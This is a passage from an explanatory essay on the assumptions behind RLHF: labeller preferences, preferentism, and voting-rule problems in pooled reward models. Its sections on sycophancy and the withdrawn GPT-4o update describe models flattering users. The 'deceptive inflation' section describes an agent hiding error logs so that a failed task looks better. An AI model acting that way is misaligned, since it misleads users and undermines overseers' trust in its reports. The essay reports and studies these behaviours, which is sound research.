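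They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, first with the simulated person and then with real participants:

| Assistant | Actions the simulated person needed | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness rating from real people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
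| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other misplaced ones.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals, but it doesn't show that they work better than comparisons, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF. They explain that single moves would be difficult to judge, since nobody can say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The imitating assistant was also a fairly weak baseline, because its expert examples came from only nine sessions. Every house used in training came with a blueprint, so the correct reward was always available, whereas few requests to a chat assistant come with anything similar.

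### Assistance games for conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues sketched, but did not test, a way the approach might replace RLHF in language models. Messages would replace building moves, and a written task description would replace the blueprint. One language model would play a user with that task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge.

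*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to carrying it out. It defines a "conversational assistance game" in which the user's goal is a sentence in plain language. The user incurs a penalty for reading a question, writing a reply or receiving the wrong kind of help, and can adjust these penalties. The assistant must weigh them, much as in the example of the firm letter.

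Other projects train assistants to ask questions without adopting the whole framework. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), the assistant can answer, ask a question or give several answers that cover different meanings of the request. Longer replies incur a larger penalty. If the penalty is 0.001 per word, adding 50 words is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct result by more than five percentage points. *SpeakRL* (2025) used 25,000 synthetic conversations, many with ambiguous requests. Its trained model's success rate was 80% higher than that of the model it started from and about 5% higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025. These results show that models can learn to ask for clarification through reinforcement learning, but not that this requires an assistance game.

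These projects simulate the user because training requires many conversations. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) hides parts of a complete request from the assistant and limits how much it can ask. It then tests the trained assistant with real people, measuring the quality of the work and the burden on the user.

Such tests are necessary because simulated users can be too helpful. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that when GPT-4o played a user with a coding problem, it wrote simple and direct messages that let the assistant solve the task. A model trained to imitate users behaved more like real ones. If GPT-4o played a tenant, it might immediately state where the tenant lives and what the lease says, and an assistant trained on such conversations would get little practice asking for these details.

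## What one choice is taken to show about a person's values

RLHF, inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games all treat what a person does as evidence of what that person wants. In RLHF the evidence is a click. When a labeller picks answer A in the deposit case, the developer concludes that the model should write more answers like A. To get from the click to that conclusion, the developer has to accept six premises:

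1. The labeller picked A because she prefers it, not because the instructions favoured it.
2. When labellers make mistakes, the mistakes are random.
3. Of any two answers, either one is better or they are equally good.
4. She would make the same choice on another day, or with the answers laid out differently.
5. She could see everything that matters about both answers.
6. Giving people what they prefer is good.

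Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, made a related list. They separated assumptions, which theorists state openly, from presumptions, which developers adopt in practice. The assumptions are that preferences exist, that people can measure all of them, that a higher reward means better behaviour, and that a best solution exists. There are six presumptions:

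| What developers presume | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| A limited amount of data is enough to find the best behaviour | The strongest evidence comes from games and control problems with one clear reward |
| Preferences that shift with time and context still make a good training target | Judging many pairs in a row may itself shift them |
| Choices between pairs are an adequate basis for human values | The record keeps only "chosen" and "rejected" |
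| One model can represent many users' preferences | Economists disagree about whether anyone can combine preferences |
| The comparisons are the only source of the model's preferences | A reward model starts as a language model with biases of its own |
| Training draws on all the preferences evenly | A question about healthcare may count the same as one about food |

### Whose preference is it?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that because professional labellers work from instructions, most of their choices are judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind", such as how well an answer follows a request or how harmless it is. A labeller might find answer A cold but still pick it because the guidelines put accuracy above warmth, in which case her choice is weak evidence about her own values.

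*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that some researchers wrote detailed rules to remove ambiguity, while others let labellers interpret the criteria. Even with detailed rules, several projects reported low agreement. Some guidelines ask labellers to work out what the user meant. With such guidelines, the labeller in the deposit case is recording her guess about a tenant's wishes, under priorities that a company chose.

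A developer can reply that labellers should apply a standard for good assistants and set aside their own preferences, as a driving examiner should apply the official standard and ignore her own taste in driving. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this reply and think it describes RLHF better than the usual account based on human preferences. But relying on such a standard gives the people who write the guidelines most of the power to choose the values. It also limits what a reward model can learn, because judgements about whether answers follow instructions contain little evidence about what is good for someone over a lifetime.

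### Errors that point the same way

The formula for a single scale of reward allows for mistakes but treats them as random, although psychologists have found many that are systematic. For example, people judge the same outcome differently when a question presents it as a loss instead of a gain, and their estimates stay too close to the first number they see.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is the best-known regular error in chat assistants. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, across four kinds of task. For example, an assistant might praise an argument more highly if the user claimed to like it, or abandon a correct answer when the user questioned it. In Anthropic's published comparisons, they found that an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views.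 Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Developers have since replaced those assistants, but the study is still useful because it traced the behaviour back to the labels.

When λ is small, training can turn a slight preference for agreeable answers into a strong tendency to produce them. If two answers are equally likely before training and people prefer the more agreeable one 56% of the time, then with λ at 0.1 the best policy produces that answer about 11 times as often as the other.

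In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because of sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

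The added signal consisted of ratings of single answers, so the episode is not direct evidence against comparisons, but comparisons didn't reveal the problem either. Before release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the release on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April.

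A developer who knows about a bias can often offset it, as OpenAI's main reward apparently had done. Finding out which choices are mistakes is harder, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone can't show this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to choices that people made after longer thought, but that might do little about flattery, because people can still enjoy it after thinking for several minutes.

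### Answers that nobody can rank

In their 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues excluded from the data any pair of clips that people had declined to compare. The reward model still gave both clips a score, so the policy could learn to favour one of them. According to Kirk and colleagues, most later projects did not let labellers say that neither answer was good.

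Some pairs of answers are hard to rank because they involve values with no common measure, which philosophers call incommensurable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who can stay in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If one answer recommends staying and another recommends leaving, a labeller may be unable to say that either is better.

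Being unable to choose between two answers is different from a tie. If the answers were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better answer, so adding a useful tip about visas to the advice to leave should settle the choice. But the labeller may still be unable to choose, even though she can see that the tip improves the advice. Giving each answer a single score cannot express this. If "stay" and "leave" have equal scores and "leave with the tip" scores higher than "leave", it must also score higher than "stay".

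Separate scores for each value can represent this kind of gap in preferences. Suppose "stay" gets 5 for freedom and 1 for security, "leave" gets 1 and 5, and "leave with the tip" gets 1 and 6. If one answer beats another only when it is at least as good on both values and better on one, the tip improves the advice to leave without putting it above the advice to stay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend research on such representations and cite experiments that found these gaps in real people's preferences.

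Most requests don't involve a choice between values as hard to compare as freedom and security. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people readily trade one value against another when they buy groceries, plan a trip or check mathematics homework, and that a single score can work well there. An assistant also has to give some answer, so a developer can't avoid favouring some answers over others. But a labeller could consistently prefer an answer that explains both options and leaves the decision to the person, without ever deciding between freedom and security. People can therefore compare answers even when the values involved are incommensurable, but it is risky to treat the resulting scores as a ranking of ways to live.

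### Preferences that change

Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often reversed their slight preferences after three days. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how a question is framed. A developer may still collect a label once and train on it repeatedly.

Random changes of mind add noise, which more labels can reduce. A lasting change is harder to deal with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how people adapt their preferences to what is available. A tenant who has only had bad landlords might prefer advice to forget about the deposit because they don't expect to win.

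One response is to treat changes of preference as learning. On this view, people gradually discover what they want, and an assistant should aim for what they would want if they were better informed. This works for a labeller who switches to answer A after looking up the deadline, but not for someone who takes up a new way of life and comes to care about different things, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. An assistant that serves only a person's current preferences may change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. If it averages over past, present and future preferences, somebody has to decide how much each should count.

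Assuming that a person's preferences are fixed causes few problems when they ask a single question about a deposit, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for short interactions. It becomes less safe when an assistant remembers a user for years and influences what that person reads, buys and believes.

### What the labeller could not see

Labellers judge what they see, and a model can affect what they see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assuming that labellers apply the usual choice formula to what they believe happened instead of what did happen.

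Suppose an AI agent is installing a program, and the labeller sees only the log. A successful installation is worth 6, a failed one −5, and not trying 0. When the installation fails, the log normally shows an error, and the labeller values the attempt at −5. But the agent could add an instruction that discards error messages, which would leave the log blank. The labeller might then think it 90% likely that the agent never tried and 10% likely that it failed, and so value the attempt at −0.5. With β at 1, the formula gives a 99% probability that she would pick the blank log over the one showing the error, although both installations failed.

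Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which a policy gives up something useful to impress the labeller. Suppose an installation worked, but a short log leaves the labeller 80% sure of that, so she values it at 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.8. A very long log would convince her, but having to read it would reduce the value to the user by 1 point, to 5. Training would favour the long log, even though the short one was worth 6.

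They proved that, under their assumptions, a policy that is optimal according to labellers' beliefs but not truly optimal must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly optimal policy. This can happen even when labellers choose sensibly given what they saw.

A developer who knows exactly what labellers could see and how they interpret it can account for this in the reward model. Lang and colleagues showed that this sometimes recovers the true reward, apart from an added constant, but in other realistic cases several rewards still fit the choices equally well. It is simpler to show labellers more, as the Skywork researchers did by giving them search engines. This is practical for judging a letter about a deposit, but much less practical for judging an agent that has worked on a piece of software all day, since few labellers will read two complete logs before choosing between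 them.

### When satisfying a preference is wrong

Suppose the labeller saw everything and made no mistake. The developer still needs a reason to think that a model should satisfy her preference. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates several things that an AI system could follow. They lead to different behaviour when a tenant asks for a letter accusing the landlord of breaking a fourteen-day rule:

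| What the assistant follows | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Write exactly that letter, false deadline included |
| Expressed intentions | Write a letter likely to recover the deposit, with the correct deadline |
| Revealed preferences | Use the angry tone that the tenant has usually chosen before |
| Informed preferences | Suggest the free dispute service, which the tenant would choose if they knew of it |
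| Interests | Advise a gentler letter, if the tenant needs a good reference more than the money |
| Values | Refuse to help hide damage that the tenant caused |

RLHF can blur the distinctions between intentions, preferences and values. A labeller guesses what a user intended, the developer records her judgement as a preference, and a company may then describe the trained model as aligned with human values.

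According to the summary in *Position* (2024), Gabriel objects to revealed preferences because people sometimes prefer things that harm them, have preferences about how others should behave, and adapt to poor circumstances. Gabriel also argues more generally that facts about what people do can't settle what anyone ought to do, because people might be choosing badly. Comparisons alone therefore can't make a model ethical, however many there are, because someone must also judge which choices it should learn from.

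The training method may also favour some moral views over others. Reinforcement learning maximises total reward, which fits theories based on achieving the greatest overall good. Gabriel thinks it may fit less well with rights, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do.

Even honest, well-informed people can judge a model differently depending on what they are asked. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Some of them might also think, after considering the writers, that nobody should offer such a model. A developer who asks only which output they enjoy will not learn of this objection.

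The best argument for relying on preferences is that the alternatives let someone else decide what is good for the tenant. A company that overrides its users for their own benefit could easily do more harm than one that sometimes indulges them. Economists and philosophers have looked for a compromise, such as ignoring choices people made while misinformed or addicted. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that every such filter depends on a value judgement from outside the preferences, because someone has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition. This is right, but some of these judgements are much easier to defend than others. Hardly anyone would object to ignoring a choice based on a false deadline, for example.

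### The case against preferentism

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace many of these premises to a broader outlook, which they call preferentism. It is the view that preferences adequately represent values and are what AI should satisfy. They divide it into four theses:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
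- A rational agent maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and developers should design and analyse AI by this standard.
- To be aligned with one person, an AI system should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
- To be aligned with many people, it should do the same for their combined preferences.

They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and they reject the view that preferences represent values. In their proposed three-stage description, a person evaluates the options by several standards, decides how much each standard matters in this situation, and then chooses. The labeller in the deposit case might judge both answers on accuracy and warmth, decide that accuracy matters more in legal advice, and pick A. If the question came from someone who had just lost a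 parent and wanted to know how to tell the children, the labeller might give warmth more weight. Her values would be the same in both cases, but a record of her choices would show only which answers she picked.

The reward model in RLHF receives the prompt as well as the answers, so with enough comparisons it could learn that people want more warmth in answers about grief and more accuracy in answers about law. But it would still lack the reasons for these preferences, which matter most in situations unlike any in the data. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their three stages as a direction for research and don't test whether they predict choices better than a single score.

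Their argument against the second thesis concerns options that a person can't rank. Suppose the person who might emigrate has a well-paid offer abroad and can't rank it against staying. She turns it down. She then receives a worse-paid offer in the same foreign country, can't rank that against staying either, and accepts it. Neither decision went against her preferences, but she has ended up with a clearly worse option than one she gave up. Some philosophers conclude that a rational person must be able to rank everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that she only needs a rule against accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. With that rule, she would refuse the second offer even though she still couldn't rank it against staying. If they are right, developers don't need to give an AI system a complete ranking of outcomes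 to protect it from such losses.

### What alignment papers mean by values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common preferentism is. They read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. They also found that 82% used preferences in place of values, 9% based values on principles, and 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly.

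The way the researchers chose papers probably raised some of these figures. They began with four widely cited papers on learning from preferences: the 2017 experiments on robots and Atari games, the two Anthropic papers from 2021 and 2022, and the InstructGPT paper. They then collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four, sorted them by number of citations, and removed those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Papers that cite work on preference training are likely to use preferences, so the 82% describes this line of research better than it describes the whole field. The 79% is more surprising, because values were a central concern in all the papers they kept.

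Two researchers judged each paper, and they often disagreed. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the rates they list for 15 separate questions average about 70%. Agreement was only 51% on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, and 54% on whether it recognised one basic value or several. The researchers discussed some of these disagreements, but not all.

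The figure for preferences is more reliable than the one for definitions. The two readers agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper based values on preferences or principles, and 75.1% of the time on whether it defined values. Chance could explain much of the agreement on definitions, because two readers who each answered "no" to a random 79% of papers would agree about 67% of the time.

### Standards for a role and thick models of value

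Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role. For a general assistant, they suggest asking what a good assistant would do. Such an assistant would admit that it is unsure what a person wants, and would help with a hard choice without pretending to know the best option. It would respect a person's deeper values as well as their immediate requests. It would also consider other people, so it might try to calm a user who wanted to hurt someone in anger.

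Developers could keep collecting comparisons under this proposal, but would treat them as evidence about the standard. Guidelines for the deposit case might ask raters which answer a good housing adviser would give. That would favour first asking where the tenant lives, even if many tenants would prefer an immediate, confident reply. The approach is harder to apply to general AI assistants because, unlike housing advisers, they have no established profession. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave society to decide the content of the standard.

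Edelman and colleagues want a more structured description of values. Philosophers call "better" a thin concept because it describes so little, and call concepts such as honesty or courage thick because they both describe and evaluate. A ranking of options is similarly thin. Someone may put work before friends out of ambition or because of pressure from others, and the ranking doesn't show which. A thick model of value would record what a person cares about and why, and separate this from impulses, fashions and addictions. It would restrict what can count as a value without choosing anyone's values for them, much as a grammar restricts sentences without deciding what people say.

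Critics also object to written principles. An assistant told to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without solving the problems, and the word "helpful" doesn't settle which is right. This objection is stronger against short lists of principles than against a document like Anthropic's current constitution, which explains the reasons for its guidance, though a model still has to interpret those reasons.

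One of the few working examples is a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. A comparison between recommending that she keep the baby and recommending the abortion would divide people sharply. The model instead asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, and the criteria they mention, such as kindness or support, become the record of their values.

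This could reveal common ground that a vote would hide, but some of the agreement may be superficial. Kirk and colleagues warn that people accept values such as helpfulness and harmlessness partly because the words are so abstract. Two people who want a compassionate answer may still disagree about what compassion requires. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

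### Is it enough to improve style and usefulness?

A developer could accept most of these criticisms and keep collecting comparisons. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert observes that RLHF began as a way to align models with human preferences, but in practice developers now use it to make models effective. The assumptions about values can be much weaker for that purpose. If most readers find one explanation clearer than another, that is good evidence that it is clearer, and developers can use that evidence without a theory of human values. Ouyang and colleagues said in 2022 that their method aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with human values more broadly.

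This is a good defence of comparisons for limited tasks, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of it, but developers can't always keep style separate from substance. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that the withdrawn update was meant to improve the model's default personality and make it feel more intuitive. The updated model encouraged some people's anger and impulsive decisions, while many were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

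If developers replaced preferences with something else, as the critics propose, they would have to elicit and measure that too. Someone has to judge whether an answer meets the standard for a good assistant, and the easiest way may be to show people two answers and ask which comes closer. Kirk and colleagues note that turning an abstract value into a rating reinforces differences in how people interpret it. In an interview, a language model may suggest a value and later record the person's polite agreement as if the value had been their own idea.

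Edelman and colleagues reply that collecting preferences already requires a theory of value. Researchers can't ask about every possible pair, so they have to decide which ones matter. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, they might ask about cases where telling the truth would be unkind, and they would need some idea of integrity to think of those cases. This is a fair point, and it means neither side can avoid making judgements about values. But thick values are still hard to measure. When Smart and colleagues used their own definitions to judge whether papers described values in a thin or a thick way, two readers agreed only 52.8% of the time.

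## What pooling many people's choices assumes

Even if every comparison showed exactly what one labeller values, a developer would still have to combine the choices of many labellers who value different things. Training a single reward model on all their comparisons does this automatically. In effect, it applies an old voting rule, which can favour an answer that would lose a direct vote against another answer.

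### Whose choices count

Ouyang and colleagues said InstructGPT mainly followed the preferences of their labellers and themselves. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), OpenAI hired the 40 labellers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and Scale AI, and took its first prompts from customers of an earlier GPT-3 model. The researchers wrote the instructions, and the freelancers chose between the answers. Forty freelancers could hardly represent everyone who later used ChatGPT. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a policy trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group follows "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

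*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) drew on a much wider group of 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers from varied places and backgrounds, including samples that match the UK and US censuses. The researchers sought out controversial topics, where people were likely to disagree, and gave no guidelines about what makes a good answer. A pseudonymous code links each rating to a survey of the participant's background and stated preferences.

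PRISM's link between labels and the people who gave them may matter more than the number of participants. When labels are anonymous, a 60–40 split could mean that everyone is unsure or that two groups firmly disagree. With PRISM, a researcher can check whether the same kinds of people are repeatedly in the minority. But the participants all spoke English and did paid work online, and even with a perfectly representative sample, researchers would still have to decide how to combine its members' preferences.

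Some evidence suggests that preferences differ between groups of users. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, sorted votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers, into four groups by the language of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model across all the votes, but it fell well short in some languages. A mixture of four models did better for the worst-served group. Some of this may reflect how well each model writes a particular language rather than differences in users' values.

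### How a second choice can win

Suppose labellers see three new answers to the tenant. Answer A advises going to court, B advises using the free dispute service, and C advises letting the money go. Of the labellers, 60% rank them A, B, C, while the other 40% hate conflict and rank them B, C, A.

A beats each rival by 60% to 40%. But if labellers see all three pairs equally often, and each answer can receive any score, the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest reward:

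| Answer | Win rates | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (court) | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.24 |
| B (dispute service) | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1.55 |
| C (let it go) | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

The reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A. If both were equally likely before training, this error would lead to a policy that gives B about 21 times as often as A when λ is 0.1.

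Ranking options by their average win rate is a form of the Borda count, a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought this connection to AI researchers' attention in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), although statisticians had long known the underlying result.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that ranking answers by reward produces the same order as ranking them by average win rate. At the best fit, no small change to an answer's reward can reduce the loss, so the answer's predicted average win rate must equal its average in the data. For B, the model predicts 58% against A and 82% against C, which averages to the observed 70%. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average against the same set of answers, so the two rankings must be identical. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate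 reward for every answer.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of preferences, with five people choosing between colours, and finds it counterintuitive that the majority's favourite loses. But B has a good claim to be the fair choice. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% rank going to court last. An assistant that gives everyone the same answer will upset fewer people with B. The Borda count is usually criticised for rewarding blandness, since an answer that nobody minds can beat one that many people love and some hate.

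The stronger objection is that B wins only because the data include C. Everyone thinks C is worse than B, and a well-trained policy would rarely produce it. If the developer removes C from the data, A beats B 60–40 and gets a reward 0.41 higher.

Even if every labeller's preferences stay the same, whether A or B gets the higher reward depends on C's share of the data. Suppose the developer draws both answers in each pair at random from a large pool. Against A or B, A's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than B's (counting a match between identical answers as a tie). Against C, B's win rate is 40 points higher than A's. B therefore gets the higher reward whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the pool.

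Language models make this problem worse because they often produce many versions of the same answer. If the model that generates the pairs often suggests giving up, versions of C will make up more of the pool. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The developer must then decide what counts as close. Two letters that differ only in a legal deadline look almost identical, but the difference could cost the tenant the deposit.

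### Strong preferences and weak ones

A comparison also leaves out how much the labeller cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* discusses information about Pell Grants, a form of financial aid, which low-income students badly need and other students don't. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to 20% of students, and the other 80% lose 1 point from the extra reading. Including it benefits students by 1.2 points on average. But if everyone picks the answer that suits them better, the answer with the information wins only 20% of comparisons.

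*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much satisfaction a method can lose in this way. In its model, each answer has a value between 0 and 1 that can differ from person to person. Each person's choices between two answers follow a Bradley–Terry model based on that person's values, with the same β for everyone. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, for the population that makes this ratio largest, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

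If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. In the worst case, the average value people could have had is then about 2.53 times what they get, so they get about 40% of it.

The following population comes close to that limit. There are 100 answers, and 20% of people value one of them, X, at 1 and the others at 0. The remaining 80% value X at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The first group nearly always picks X, while the second weakly prefers the others and picks X about 38% of the time. Overall, every answer, including X, wins about half its comparisons. X has an average value of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but the win rates don't distinguish it, so a method could find X only by luck, even with more comparisons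 of the same kind.

The figure of 2.53 describes an extreme case, and nobody has measured it in a real chatbot. It assumes many possible answers, a particular value of β, unlimited data, and a policy that can move any distance from the starting model. If each person makes two or more comparisons, a well-designed method might detect that the same people keep choosing X-like answers. The limit still applies to any method, including RLHF, that rarely picks an answer that loses to all the others.

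Gölz and colleagues compared RLHF with *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which does not give each answer a single score. It trains a model to predict the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another. Two policies are then trained against each other to produce the preferred answer. Training aims for an equilibrium, where neither policy can win more often by changing alone. A policy at equilibrium wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival policy.

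This method can handle circular preferences. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each answer beats one rival two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time, whereas a reward model would score all three equally, so how often each was given would depend on the starting model.

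At β = 5, the bounds are:

| Method | Worst case with no KL limit | Worst case with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | More than 2.53, at most about 6.4 | No known fixed bound; can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | 2.53 | 2.53 |

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse when labellers compare answers that the starting model rarely gives. Suppose that model nearly always gives X or Y, but labellers see a third answer, Z, 200 times as often as either. For 97% of people, Z is worth 1, X is worth 0.2 and Y is worth nothing. For the other 3%, Y is worth 1 and the other two are worth nothing. X and Y both usually lose to Z, but Y loses slightly less often because the 3% strongly prefer it, so Y gets a higher reward than X.

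The KL limit keeps the policy from switching to Z, so it has to choose between X and Y, which labellers have rarely compared with each other. It picks Y, which has an average value of 0.03, over X, which has 0.19. Nash learning avoids this because it compares the policy only with other policies that stay within the limit.

On-policy data should reduce the risk, but Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can be even when the compared responses come from the starting model. Developers also mix in other data, as Meta did with public comparisons.

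### Rules that a fair method should follow

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, also judges voting methods by whether they follow certain basic rules, called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it must get the higher reward.
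- Pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards must follow that ranking.

The rewards in the court example break the majority rule, since they put B first and the majority's ranking is A, B, C. They satisfy the unanimity rule, because everyone prefers B to C and B scores higher than C. Ordinary training always satisfies the unanimity rule when every answer can have its own score.

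Real reward models can't give every answer a separate score, because they have to judge answers they haven't seen before. Ge and colleagues studied the simple kind that adds up weighted features, and proved that the standard training loss can then break both rules. Suppose the only features are how formal and how complete an answer is. For 60% of people, an answer's value is its formality plus its completeness. The other 40% dislike formality and don't care about completeness:

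| Answer | Formality | Completeness | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Choices between each pair of P, Q and R split 60–40, and the best-fitting reward model scores P about 0.27 above Q and Q about 0.27 above R. P and Q are equally complete, so a unit of formality must add 0.27 to the score. Q has one more unit of both formality and completeness than R but also scores only 0.27 higher, so completeness must add nothing. The model therefore scores S below R for being slightly less formal, although everyone prefers S. In their proof, Ge and colleagues added near-copies of all three answers to the training data, including one like S, and the model still scored S below R.

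*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget. The most common comparisons, and those with the largest differences in features, have the most influence on how the reward model allocates the budget, so a small difference can receive little of it even if everyone cares about that difference.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width, under certain limits on their settings. They also found that choosing the comparisons carefully can help. A weighted sum of features respects unanimity, under some further assumptions, if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equally large, but the majority rule can still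 fail.

Their "voters" are written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than people. This makes unanimity a more practical concern, because three principles often all favor the same answer, which is rare among thousands of people. If unanimity failed, an answer that is less helpful and more harmful than another would get the higher reward.

A method can also impose the rules directly. Ge and colleagues designed one that builds a ranking from the top, favouring answers that win the most majority contests and never contradicting a unanimous preference. It assumes that a weighted sum of features can reproduce each person's ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) dropped this assumption in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They add a correction to each answer's score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the rules. New answers have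 no such corrections, so a second version also trains the weighted sum to make fewer mistakes without them. On a real dataset, it broke the rules 16% less often than ordinary training did, which is a useful improvement but left most of the violations in place.

These proofs show that failures are possible, but not how common they are. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that RLHF differs from an election in ways that affect how the classic results apply. For instance, voters in an election see every candidate, while labellers see only a tiny sample of the answers a model could give.

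### Why RLHF works anyway

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, asked why RLHF performs so well even though it breaks so many rules for pooling people's choices. Their explanation is that usually only one person labels each pair, so every recorded win rate is either 0% or 100%. They proved that if one answer wins all its recorded comparisons, the reward model ranks it first.

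The same is true if several people label each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. In the court example, A then beats both rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A gets the highest reward. This is equivalent to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats. A decision that looks like routine data cleaning can therefore change the assistant's advice from the dispute service to the court.

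The result for single labels is less reassuring, because the winner in the recorded data may not be the answer that most people prefer. If a different random person labels each of the three pairs, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the other 24% of cases, each answer wins once. But a reward model learns from many similar prompts at once, so it probably averages over many labellers, which would again produce something like the Borda count.

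A simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that people agree about most of what they want from an assistant. Few would prefer code that crashes or a summary that invents facts. When nearly everyone ranks the answers in the same order, all these voting rules pick the same winner. The choice of rule matters when people disagree, and Xiao and colleagues found that RLHF then fails a test of fairness between groups.

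### Mistakes or real differences?

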